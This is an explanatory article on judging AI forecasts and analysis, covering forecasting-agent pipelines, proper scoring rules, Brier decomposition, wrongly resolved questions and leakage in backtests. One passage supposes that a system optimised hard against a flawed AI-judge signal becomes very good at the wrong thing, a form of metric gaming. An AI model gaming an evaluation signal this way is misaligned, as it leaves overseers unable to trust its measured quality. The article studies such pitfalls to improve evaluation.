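# Evaluating AI Forecasts and Analysis with Metrics and Expert Review

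## Forecasts, analysis and the two ways of judging them

A forecast gives a probability, or a range of values with probabilities, for something not yet known. An example is a 30% chance that a central bank cuts interest rates in March. An analysis is a written account that explains a situation, weighs evidence or advises on what to do. Governments, banks and consultancies have long paid people to write both. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too, often in minutes and for a few dollars, and the best AI forecasting systems rival top human forecasters. People who act on this work need a way to judge its quality. They can compute a score by a fixed rule or have a qualified person read the work and judge it.

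### How an AI system answers a forecasting question

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tried a commercial forecasting system from FutureSearch. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (copies of a model that each research part of the question) and retrieved 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it returned a forecast of 7%, with 212 sources and a rationale, the written explanation that accompanies a forecast. The rationale gave four reasons. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work on vaccines against them has failed. The project's own timetable leaves little room for trials, approval and mass use. Few people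 would keep using a nasal spray regularly to prevent a mild illness. The US does not routinely count colds, so a halving might be hard to demonstrate even if it happened. A second system, from Preseen, returned 8.8%. A human superforecaster, a person with a top record in forecasting tournaments, gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question's wording.

Such a system is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that directs its work. The work begins with research. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic's system handles the question of whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026. Search agents (models that can run web searches and decide what to look up next) collect material on the military build-up in the Caribbean, President Trump's statements and the Venezuelan economy. The system condenses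 this material into a prompt for a second model, which makes the prediction. The second model sets out several scenarios that could lead to the event and gives each one a weight w and a curve F for the chance that the event has happened by date d. The predicted probability is the weighted sum w₁F₁(d) + w₂F₂(d) + …, with d set to the question's deadline.

A single run of this kind is unstable. According to *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, a run may miss a key fact, use the wrong base rate (how often events of that kind happen), or produce an outlier by chance. The system described in the report therefore runs several agents independently, and each does its own searches and estimates its own probability. A plain average of these estimates was hard to beat. When the team had a model read all the forecasts and choose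 a final number, the result was less accurate than the average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The team then switched to a narrower task, in which a supervisor model looks for points on which the agents disagree, runs further searches to resolve them, and only then produces a combined forecast.

Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% may get a forecast of 60%. They correct this with a further step, Platt scaling, which uses a fitted curve to move each probability away from 50%. A simple version multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of two, 60% becomes 69% and 90% becomes about 99%.

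It is unclear which of these parts matter most. Metaculus, a platform that runs forecasting tournaments, surveyed the makers of 48 competing bots for *What AI forecasting strategy works best* (2026). The makers reported splitting questions into sub-questions, scraping websites, estimating base rates, checking similar questions on prediction markets, having a model criticise its own forecast, and aggregating several forecasts. After Metaculus corrected for having run 33 tests, no single feature had a statistically significant correlation with a bot's score. But the correlations were based on about 40 bots, so the tests could easily have missed a real effect.

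The rationale often does not show how the number was derived, though readers will naturally assume it does. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, observe that current agents tend to list evidence, weigh it in prose and then attach a probability, with no explicit path from one to the other. FutureSearch's four points on the common cold, for example, are good reasons for a low number, but they give no reason to choose 7% over 3% or 12%. Cao and colleagues propose that the system start with a base probability p₀, derived from a quantitative model where a suitable one exists, and convert it to odds, o₀ = p₀/(1 − p₀). Each further consideration then gets a multiplier, above 1 if it favours the event and below 1 if it counts against it. The final odds o are o₀ times all the multipliers, and the forecast is o/(1 + o). For example, a base probability of 10% gives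 odds of 1 to 9. If one factor doubles the odds and another cuts them by a quarter, the final odds are 1 to 6, a forecast of about 14%.

A reader can now dispute each multiplier separately. But the multipliers are still estimates that depend on the model's judgement, and multiplying them is valid only if the factors are independent of one another given the outcome.

### What an AI research report contains

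Products that write longer analyses are called "deep research" agents. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines such an agent as a system that turns evidence from the web into a structured analytical report. The paper requires the report to support its statements with evidence, reconcile its sources with one another, and complete the user's task.

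*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the Chinese company Meituan, describes in unusual detail how one of these reports is produced. Several planning models each search briefly and draft an outline. Other models merge the outlines, check for gaps and revise until the plan lists the questions, required cases and possible sources for every section. Separate research models then investigate and write their sections in parallel, with citations. An editing model reads the assembled draft and chooses which section should keep material that appears twice, and other models make the changes.

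In one recorded case, the user asked for a review of portfolio management, from classical theory to machine learning. The plan had 19 subsections. The model that looks for gaps flagged a missing line of work, "Deep Portfolio Theory", and the revision added it. The finished report still lacked some items on the marking list, including constant proportion portfolio insurance, an established investment strategy. It also referred readers to a section "S1.5", whose heading lacked that label. A long report with citations throughout can still be incomplete, and a reader new to the field would have no way to tell.

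Two reports on one question can also differ without either being wrong. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to assess Japan's elderly consumer market from 2020 to 2050. One report compares three demand scenarios and concludes that total demand could hold steady if higher spending per person offsets a smaller elderly population. The other divides the market by age, income and living arrangement, and finds opportunities in home care for people who live alone and in travel for active retirees. A finance ministry would probably want the first report and a delivery company the second.

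### What an event can settle

Some of this work can eventually be checked against what happens. For example, by the end of 2040 it will be clear whether the rate of colds in the US has halved. A question resolves when its answer becomes known, and anyone can then compare the forecast with the outcome. One resolved question proves little, since a forecast of 7% is compatible with either outcome, but a few hundred form a track record.

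Most analysis has no such date. Statistics on how much elderly people in Japan spend in 2050 will test the demand scenarios, but they won't show whether dividing the market by living arrangement was the right way to understand it. Advice is harder still to judge, because a client who takes it never sees what would have happened if they had ignored it.

A single document can contain both forecasts and analysis, since many reports include forecasts and every rationale for a forecast is a small piece of analysis. A precise question also doesn't guarantee a clear answer. If nobody counts colds reliably, people may disagree about which data to use when judging the forecast for 2040. Even weather forecasters, who can check their forecasts against instruments, have imperfect data. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes in its guide to forecast verification that observations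 contain errors, which verifiers mostly ignore, and that they can do so as long as those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts.

### Four things that people call quality

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three meanings of "good" in weather forecasting. A forecast has consistency if it matches what the forecaster really believes, quality if it matches what happened, and value if it benefits someone making a decision. Quality and value don't always go together, and Murphy wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" (quoted in *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson, 2014). CAWCR gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right and helps almost nobody. It also describes a computer model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. That forecast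 would score poorly on standard measures, but it could be very useful to the person writing the public forecast.

For AI forecasts and analysis, four senses of quality need separate names:

- **Correct outcome:** events turned out as the work said they would, or as it said was likely.
- **Sound evidence:** the facts are true, the sources are reliable, and the sources support the statements that cite them.
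- **Sound reasoning:** the conclusions follow from the evidence, and the work deals with what counts against them.
- **Usefulness for a decision:** the work reaches someone in time, on the point they have to decide, in a form that could change what they do.

Suppose a food importer asks an AI system whether a dock strike will end within the month. The system's report gives an 80% chance that it will. It accurately cites the union's statements, the employers' offer and the dates of the last three strikes at the port. It concludes that this strike will be short because those were, although they were about pay and this one is about machines that would replace the dockers. Two weeks later, an emergency law that the report did not account for sends everyone back to work. The forecast was correct and the evidence was sound, but the reasoning was poor. The report was also no use to the importer,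 who had three days to choose another port and needed to know about the first week.

People find it hard to judge reasoning separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave subjects descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes. The subjects understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, but they still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. A reviewer who knows that the strike ended will probably be kinder to the report than it deserves, which is a reason to have reviewers assess the reasoning before the outcome is known.

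### Metrics, reviewers, rubrics and AI judges

A metric is a number calculated from a system's outputs by a fixed rule. The usual metric for forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Expert review is a qualified person's judgement of an output, in words, ratings or comparisons. Rubrics and AI judges fall between the two and are meant to make judgement cheaper and more uniform. A rubric is a written list of criteria against which someone marks an output. For the Japanese market report, one criterion might be that every spending estimate comes with the population it covers and the assumptions behind it. An AI judge is a language model that marks or compares outputs in place of a person, with or without a rubric.

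| | Cost | Speed | Repeatability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Very low once the rule and the data exist | Immediate, but a forecast score must wait for the event | Exact: the same inputs give the same number | Any number of outputs, but only what the rule counts |
| Expert review | High, and highest where few people know the subject | Hours to weeks | Uneven: experts differ, and one expert may differ from day to day | Few outputs, but any fault or merit a reader can notice |
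| Rubric | High to write, low to reuse | Slow to prepare, quick to apply | Better than free judgement, though markers may read a criterion differently | Only the qualities on the list |
| AI judge | Low | Seconds to minutes | Uneven: the prompt, the order of the texts or a new model version may change the verdict | Very many outputs, but it may share the blind spots of the system it marks |

Evaluators tend to judge forecasts with metrics and analysis with reviewers, but not always. Meteorologists still compare forecasts with observations by eye, a method that CAWCR recommends alongside statistics while warning that it is open to personal bias. A research report can easily receive a numerical score, such as 76 out of 100. If that score comes from an AI judge using a rubric, it is an average of opinions. It may look like a Brier score, but a Brier score measures forecasts against what actually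 happened.

### Where ground truth runs out

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, expects this difference to become a bottleneck. Its *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026) examines AI tools that help people find out what is true, and what happens once AI systems do most of the work of building them. Skill and effort then become plentiful, but other things stay scarce, including ground truth, meaning a signal of what "good" is that developers can use to improve a tool. Coding agents became so capable partly because their makers had that signal. Forethought considers it "relatively straightforward" to get for forecasting accuracy but hard to get for conceptual work, because a reader may be unable to tell whether a clarification is "actually clarifying, rather than just satisfying".

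On this argument, tools can become fairly useful without any such signal, because the underlying models have general good sense, but the lack of one becomes a problem when someone tries to make the tools excellent. Human judgement could supply the signal, but it becomes the expensive part of the process as the rest is automated. AI judges could supply it cheaply, but somebody would have to make sure that errors in the first judge shrink rather than grow as later systems learn from it. If developers optimise a system hard against a flawed signal, it may also become very good at the wrong thing. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its link with what it stood for once it becomes a target.

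This is a prediction about how research will go, and Forethought offers no measurements for it. It is also slightly too favorable to forecasting, since Forethought concedes in a footnote that very long-run forecasts have well-defined answers that nobody can get in time. Forethought's earlier *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) went further and grouped forecasting with policy, strategy and philosophy as work that typically has poorer feedback than building technology. Its example was a forecast of whether releasing a powerful technology would cause an irreversible catastrophe. The two positions are compatible if the dividing line is how soon and how clearly an answer arrives. A developer who wants to improve a system this year can check its forecast of next month's election against the result, but must judge its answer to a question about 2040 much as one would judge an essay,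 because there is very little ground truth for it yet.

Ground truth of this sort also covers only the first of the four senses of quality. Even a long record of accurate forecasts doesn't establish that a particular rationale is sound or that the forecasts were worth having. People who commission, buy or act on such work need to decide when to trust a metric, when to trust a reviewer, and when to insist on both.

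## How probability forecasts are scored

Once a question has resolved, scoring a forecast takes one line of arithmetic, but evaluators need to choose the scoring rule carefully because forecasters adapt to it. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their score than to work out the weather. He wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way", and found one for forecasts stated as probabilities.

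### The Brier score and the log score

Let p be the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a single forecast:

- **Brier score** = (p − y)²
- **Log score** = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The minus sign makes lower scores better, as with the Brier score. Some authors omit it, so higher scores are better. Brier's original formula adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", which doubles every score and gives a range from 0 to 2. Anyone comparing two published scores should first check that they use the same version of the formula.

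Suppose a system makes three forecasts, and the third goes badly wrong.

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% that a central bank cuts rates in March | It cuts | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 20% that a minister resigns by summer | The minister stays | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 95% that a dock strike ends within the month | It continues | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| Mean | | 0.34 | 1.19 |

A forecaster who said 50% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69, so one confident mistake has left the system with worse scores than that under both rules. The log score penalizes a still more confident mistake much more heavily. If the system had given the strike a 99.9% chance of ending, its Brier score on that question would have risen only from 0.90 to 0.998, while its log score would have risen from 3.00 to 6.91. A Brier score can't exceed 1, but a forecaster who gives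 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite log score, and their average stays infinite however good their later forecasts are.

### Why an honest probability scores best

Suppose that an event has a true probability q and the forecaster reports p. The event happens with probability q, for a Brier score of (1 − p)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − q, for a score of p². The expected score is therefore

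q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot affect the first term on the right. The second is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. If q is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 90% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30. Forecasters rarely know q, but the algebra is the same if q stands for the probability they believe, so they expect the lowest score when they report that probability.

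A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if the honest report scores better in expectation than every other. The log score is strictly proper too. Its expected value is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), whose slope is zero only at p = q, where the reported probability equals the forecaster's belief.

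Scoring a forecast by the distance between p and y, without squaring it, fails this test. If q is 70%, an honest report has an expected error of 0.42, but a report of 100% has an expected error of only 0.30, so a forecaster who wants a good score should claim to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery give this rule, in the equivalent form of a reward equal to the probability placed on the outcome that occurred, as an example of an intuitively appealing rule that is improper.

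A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. In a contest that rewards only first place, however, a forecaster may have a better chance of winning by gambling on probabilities they don't believe.

### The trouble with counting correct calls

A simpler method is to count how often a forecast falls on the right side of 50%. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasters who say 51%, 70% or 99% will all be right 70% of the time. Accuracy is therefore proper, because no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, but not strictly proper, because a wildly exaggerated forecast can score just as well. It doesn't distinguish between 51% and 99%, even though the food importer waiting on the dock strike would act very differently on each.

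Accuracy can also rank a useless forecaster above a useful one. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the tornado forecasts that J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, made for 18 districts in the spring of 1884. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. G. K. Gilbert replied that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. But that person would have missed all 51 tornadoes that occurred, while Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and correctly predicted 28 of them.

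Several studies of language models as forecasters report accuracy alongside other measures. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main metric for yes-or-no questions.

### Choosing between proper rules

The Brier score and the log score both favour honesty, but the choice between them matters because real forecasters are imperfect and the two rules penalise errors differently. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and one forecaster says 0.01% while another says 5%. The first has the better expected Brier score, because 0.01% is closer to 1% than 5% is. The second has the better expected log score, because the first receives a huge penalty in the 1% of cases where the event happens. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*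 that such disagreements persist even with unlimited data.

A result that Gneiting and Raftery take from the statistician Schervish connects this choice to decisions. Say the importer will book another port if the chance of a long strike exceeds some threshold c, which is lower the cheaper it is to rebook. A forecast does harm only if it falls on the wrong side of c. Averaging that harm over all possible thresholds, equally weighted, gives the Brier score (apart from a constant factor). The log score comes from the same average with weights of 1/(c(1 − c)), which grow without limit near 0 and 1. It therefore suits users who would act on a very small probability, such as someone planning for a dam failure. Accuracy puts all the weight on a threshold of exactly 50%.

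The forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and the log score, respectively, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. Paleka and colleagues recommend that studies of AI forecasters report both scores, along with calibration. That seems right for a general-purpose system, because its makers can't know what its users' thresholds will be.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

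A mean Brier score of 0.145 could come from a good forecaster on hard questions or a poor one on easy questions. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), Allan Murphy showed how to separate these possibilities. The evaluator groups the forecasts by the probability given and compares each group with what happened. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts in group k, pₖ the probability given, oₖ the share of those events that happened, N the total number of forecasts, and b the share of all events that happened. Then

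Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

- **Calibration error** = the sum over groups of (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)². It is zero if events given 40% happen 40% of the time, and so on for every group.
- **Discrimination** = the sum over groups of (nₖ/N)(oₖ − b)². It is large if the forecaster's high and low probabilities pick out events that really do differ in how often they happen.
- **Uncertainty** = b(1 − b). It depends only on the questions.

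Here is an invented record of 100 forecasts, in which 30 of the events happened.

| Probability given | Forecasts | Events that happened | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 (10%) | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| 40% | 30 | 9 (30%) | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| 90% | 20 | 16 (80%) | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| All | 100 | 30 (30%) | 0.005 | 0.070 |

Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210, so the Brier score is 0.005 − 0.070 + 0.210 = 0.145. The 30 forecasts of 40% add nothing to discrimination because those events happened at the same rate as events in the whole set.

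Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, offers an easier way to understand the terms. The first step is to replace each forecast with the frequency observed in its group, so that every 40% becomes 30% and every 90% becomes 80%. The corrected forecasts score 0.140, and the improvement of 0.005 is the calibration error. Replacing every forecast with the base rate of 30% gives a score of 0.210, and the difference between 0.210 and 0.140 is the discrimination.

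Zhu and Ebert write in the CAWCR guide to forecast verification that statistical correction can in principle always fix poor calibration but can't improve discrimination. Platt scaling, which Alur and colleagues use, is one such correction. It moves every forecast of 60% by the same amount, so two events forecast at 60% still get equal probabilities even if one is more likely.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) applied the split to AI forecasts. Their system at FutureSearch wrote 1,499 questions, mostly from news articles, about events in the last months of 2025. Research agents gathered evidence on each question, and five models used it to estimate probabilities. About 29% of the events happened, so the uncertainty term was 0.207 for every model.

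| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

Most of the gap between the best and worst models comes from discrimination. Perfect recalibration would lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's score to about 0.153, still much worse than Gemini 3 Pro's. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but had a worse overall score. All five models also leaned towards "yes", with average forecasts between 37% and 42%.

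In the same paper, separating calibration from discrimination changes how one result should be read. On a random 500 of the questions, agents first researched and forecast several sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but discrimination also worsened, from 0.091 to 0.083. Bosse and colleagues present the better score as a benefit of extra effort. The extra research made the probabilities better calibrated without making the model better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and a simple statistical correction might have improved the score as much. With only 500 questions, though, the calibration and discrimination figures are both noisy.

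Some of the noise comes from grouping the forecasts. Most systems give probabilities such as 37% or 62%, so the evaluator has to put nearby values into bins, and Siegert notes that the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the score. Very narrow bins are worse, because if each bin held a single forecast, the observed frequency in it would be 0 or 1, and any forecaster would appear to have perfect discrimination.

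### Good calibration with no information

Calibration is easy to explain, and companies like to advertise it. Paleka and colleagues show how little it can mean by imagining a conclave in which 100 cardinals elect one of themselves pope. The evaluator asks a separate question about whether each cardinal will become pope.

One forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of being elected pope. Exactly one is elected, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they give no information beyond the number of cardinals. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. These forecasts are less well calibrated, because one in five (20%) of the 10% forecasts came true and none of the 0.5% forecasts did.

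The Brier score gets the order right:

- 1% for everyone: (0.99² + 99 × 0.01²)/100 = 0.0099
- Five front-runners: (0.9² + 4 × 0.1² + 95 × 0.005²)/100 ≈ 0.0085

The second forecaster's discrimination of 0.0019 more than offsets its calibration error of about 0.0005. The log score separates the two forecasters more sharply, at 0.056 against 0.032.

The example favors the second forecaster because one of the front-runners wins. Had an outsider won, that forecaster's Brier score would have been about 0.0104, slightly worse than the score for giving everyone 1%. Singling out the five improves the score on average as long as the chance that one of them wins is above roughly 28%, and the forecaster put it at 50%.

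The poor calibration is also partly a result of having only one event. When one of five front-runners can be elected, the observed frequency among them can be 0% or 20%, but never 10%, so even a forecaster with exactly the right probabilities would look miscalibrated after a single conclave. Measuring calibration requires many independent events, and a hundred questions about one election are closer to one event than to a hundred. Brier warned that a close match between stated and observed probabilities doesn't show how useful forecasts are. Their usefulness also depends on how often they move towards 0% or 100%.

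### Forecasts of numbers

Many questions ask for a quantity, such as how many days a strike will last. A full answer is a probability distribution, and the usual score for it is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the quantity turns out to be x or less, and let y be its actual value. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the actual value is x or less and 0 otherwise. Each threshold x poses a yes-or-no question (will the strike last x days or fewer?), the squared term is the Brier score for it, and the integral adds these up over all thresholds.

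Suppose a system gives equal chances to a strike of 7, 14 or 28 days, and the strike lasts 14. For thresholds from 7 up to 14 days, the forecast probability that the strike has ended is 1/3 and the right answer is "no", so this range adds (1/3)² × 7 to the score. For thresholds from 14 up to 28 days, the probability is 2/3 and the right answer is "yes", so this range adds (1 − 2/3)² × 14. The total is about 2.3 days. If the strike had lasted 28 days, the score would have been 7 days.

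The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has the same unit as the quantity being forecast, so a forecast of a strike's length in days gets a score in days. If the forecast is a single number, CRPS equals the absolute error. A prediction of 14 days would score 0 if the strike lasted 14 days and 14 if it lasted 28. Evaluators can therefore compare a cautious distribution directly with a single-number forecast. However, averaging errors in days with errors in dollars makes no sense until someone converts them to a common scale.

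The log score also works for numbers, with the forecast's probability density at the actual value in place of p. But it gives no credit for near misses, such as being nearly sure of 13 days when the answer is 14. Gneiting and Raftery report that the statistician Bernardo argued that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, while atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that take account of distance. For most practical forecasts the atmospheric scientists have the better case, since a forecast that is out by one day is usually almost as useful as a correct one. A forecasting competition in 2005 also revealed a loophole in the density version. If the answers can take only certain values, entrants can put very tall, thin spikes of density on those values and get excellent scores.

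### Why scores on different questions don't compare

A forecaster who knows only the base rate b, and reports it every time, has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 if half of the events happen and 0.0475 if one in twenty does. A score of 0.10 would be very good on the first set of questions but worse than reporting the base rate on the second. For the same reason, questions about rare events hardly affect the average over a mixed set. The forecast date also matters, since an election is much easier to predict the day before the vote than three months earlier. Gneiting and Raftery conclude that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

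Scores also depend on which questions happen to be drawn. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro working from the same research scored 0.134 on the full set of questions and 0.141 on the random 500. That 0.007 difference, due only to the draw of questions, is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. When two systems answer the same questions, much of this chance variation cancels out. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of 10,000 random resamples of the questions, even though the margins of error on their separate scores overlapped.

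Even when two forecasters answer the same questions, it takes many questions to detect a small difference in their accuracy. Suppose that events happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while the other always says 60%. The expected gap in their Brier scores is (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01, but the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes around 340 independent questions before the expected gap is twice the standard error of the average gap.

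A common way to put different question sets on one scale is a skill score, 1 − B/B_ref, where B is the system's Brier score and B_ref is the score of a simple reference forecast. Measured against its own base rate, the invented record above has a skill of 1 − 0.145/0.210, or 31%. Skill can depend heavily on the choice of reference. Siegert scored forecasts of European summer temperatures, using CRPS in place of the Brier score. Their skill was more than a third against the long-run average, but under a quarter against a reference that also used the previous summer's temperature. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although the benefit of misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows. Researchers can also compare systems that answered different questions by estimating how hard each question was and adjusting for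 it.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

All these scores are calculated by comparing forecasts with recorded answers, some of which will be wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite repeated mistaken or disputed resolutions on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and error rates of 1–5% in a question set that a language model resolved by searching the web. Bosse and colleagues used three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro to resolve questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 to break ties, then had an expert forecaster check 100 answers by hand. Two answers were the wrong way round, and two more questions should have had no answer because the data they relied on didn't exist. From this sample, the team estimated an error rate of about 5%, with a plausible range from under 2% to nearly 10%.

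The hardest questions were those where "no" means that something obscure did not happen. For example, the Gemini agents were wrong about whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or entities linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list. Finding no news of a minor sanctions decision is weak evidence that nobody made one.

Errors like these change which forecast scores best. Suppose that a random fraction η of answers are reversed. An event with true probability q is then recorded as a "yes" with probability η + (1 − 2η)q, and under a strictly proper rule, reporting that number gives a better expected score than reporting q. With 2% of answers reversed, a forecaster who knows that an event has a 1% chance gets the best expected score by reporting about 3%. The log score heavily penalises forecasters who ignore this. If a system gives 99.9% to an event that happens but is recorded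 as not happening, its log score on that question is about as bad as the combined log score of ten 50% forecasts.

Paleka and colleagues considered a simple case where true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the forecaster never goes below some floor t or above 1 − t. The floor that gives the best log score is t = 2η/(1 + 2η), where η is the rate at which questions are resolved incorrectly. At an error rate of 5%, the forecaster should stay between 9% and 91%, even when they know the true probability. This improves the expected score only from 0.550 to 0.545. The gain would be larger in a set full of near-certain questions, but those are also the questions where a user most needs to know whether the risk is 1% or 9%. The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely on every question. In practice they cluster on vague questions and hard-to-find data, so a shrewd forecaster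 would avoid extreme probabilities mainly on those, and those forecasts would reflect how the outcome might be recorded as well as how likely the event is.

The remedy is to check the answers, which is slow. Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question carefully by hand, even with AI help, so checking all 1,499 would take more than 300 hours. Checking only the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed would take under 30 hours, but would miss any error that all three shared. Rechecking only the questions on which a confident system was marked wrong finds mistakes quickly, but it corrects only those that hurt that system's score and leaves those that helped it, so the system will look better than it is.

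## Testing on past, future and simulated events

A Brier score measures foresight only if the forecaster did not already know the answer. This is hard to guarantee for a language model, which was trained on much of the web up to some date and can often search for the rest. The cleanest test is to ask it questions that nobody can answer yet and wait for the outcomes. Developers who release a new model every few months don't want to wait, so they run backtests, which use past events and try to limit the system to information available at the time.

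*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways later information can leak into a backtest, through the material a system receives and through its training data. Paleka and colleagues add a third, in which the choice of question gives away the answer.

### Questions that give away their answers

Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so by 2025 the question had a known answer and could be used in a backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before then. A system that knew it was taking the test in 2025 could therefore work out that the answer was "no" without knowing anything about her health.

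Paleka and colleagues found the same flaw in published test sets. In one set of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8% had resolved before their deadlines. One question was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. If it already had an answer by January 2024, that answer had to be "yes". In another set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial in this way. Keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date fixes the problem but leaves fewer questions.

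Questions written after the event from news reports have a different bias, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues judged more than 90% of the questions in that set to be too specific, though they acknowledge that this is subjective. For a firmer measure, they trained a small language model from 2021 on part of the set, without any news articles. It answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The model had no information about the events, so it must have learned what kind of wording goes with a "yes".

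### Search engines that return the future

Most forecasting systems search the web, so a backtest has to hide everything published after the forecast date. Researchers usually do this with a search engine's date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus. They collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model grade each page for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the forecast date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

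The leaks happened in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 had been updated until 2023. An old article about North Korea had a sidebar linking to news of a recent launch. Some pages displayed the wrong date. The subtlest leak was a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which almost ruled out a war by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. The team chose these questions because they had leaks, so the difference shows how much a leak can distort a score, but not how much the average backtest overstates accuracy.

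Tao, Li and Fan (2026) made a better comparison in *ForecastGym*. They saved search results while questions were still open, then repeated the searches with date filters after the events. Gemini 3.8 Flash used each set of results to make forecasts for 60 questions.

| Search results | Questions with the answer all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved before the event | 10% | 0.224 |
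| Tavily, filtered search afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered search afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, filtered search afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% in the first row consists mostly of facts that were already public and false alarms by the AI judge. A developer who saw only the Exa result would think they had built an extraordinary forecaster.

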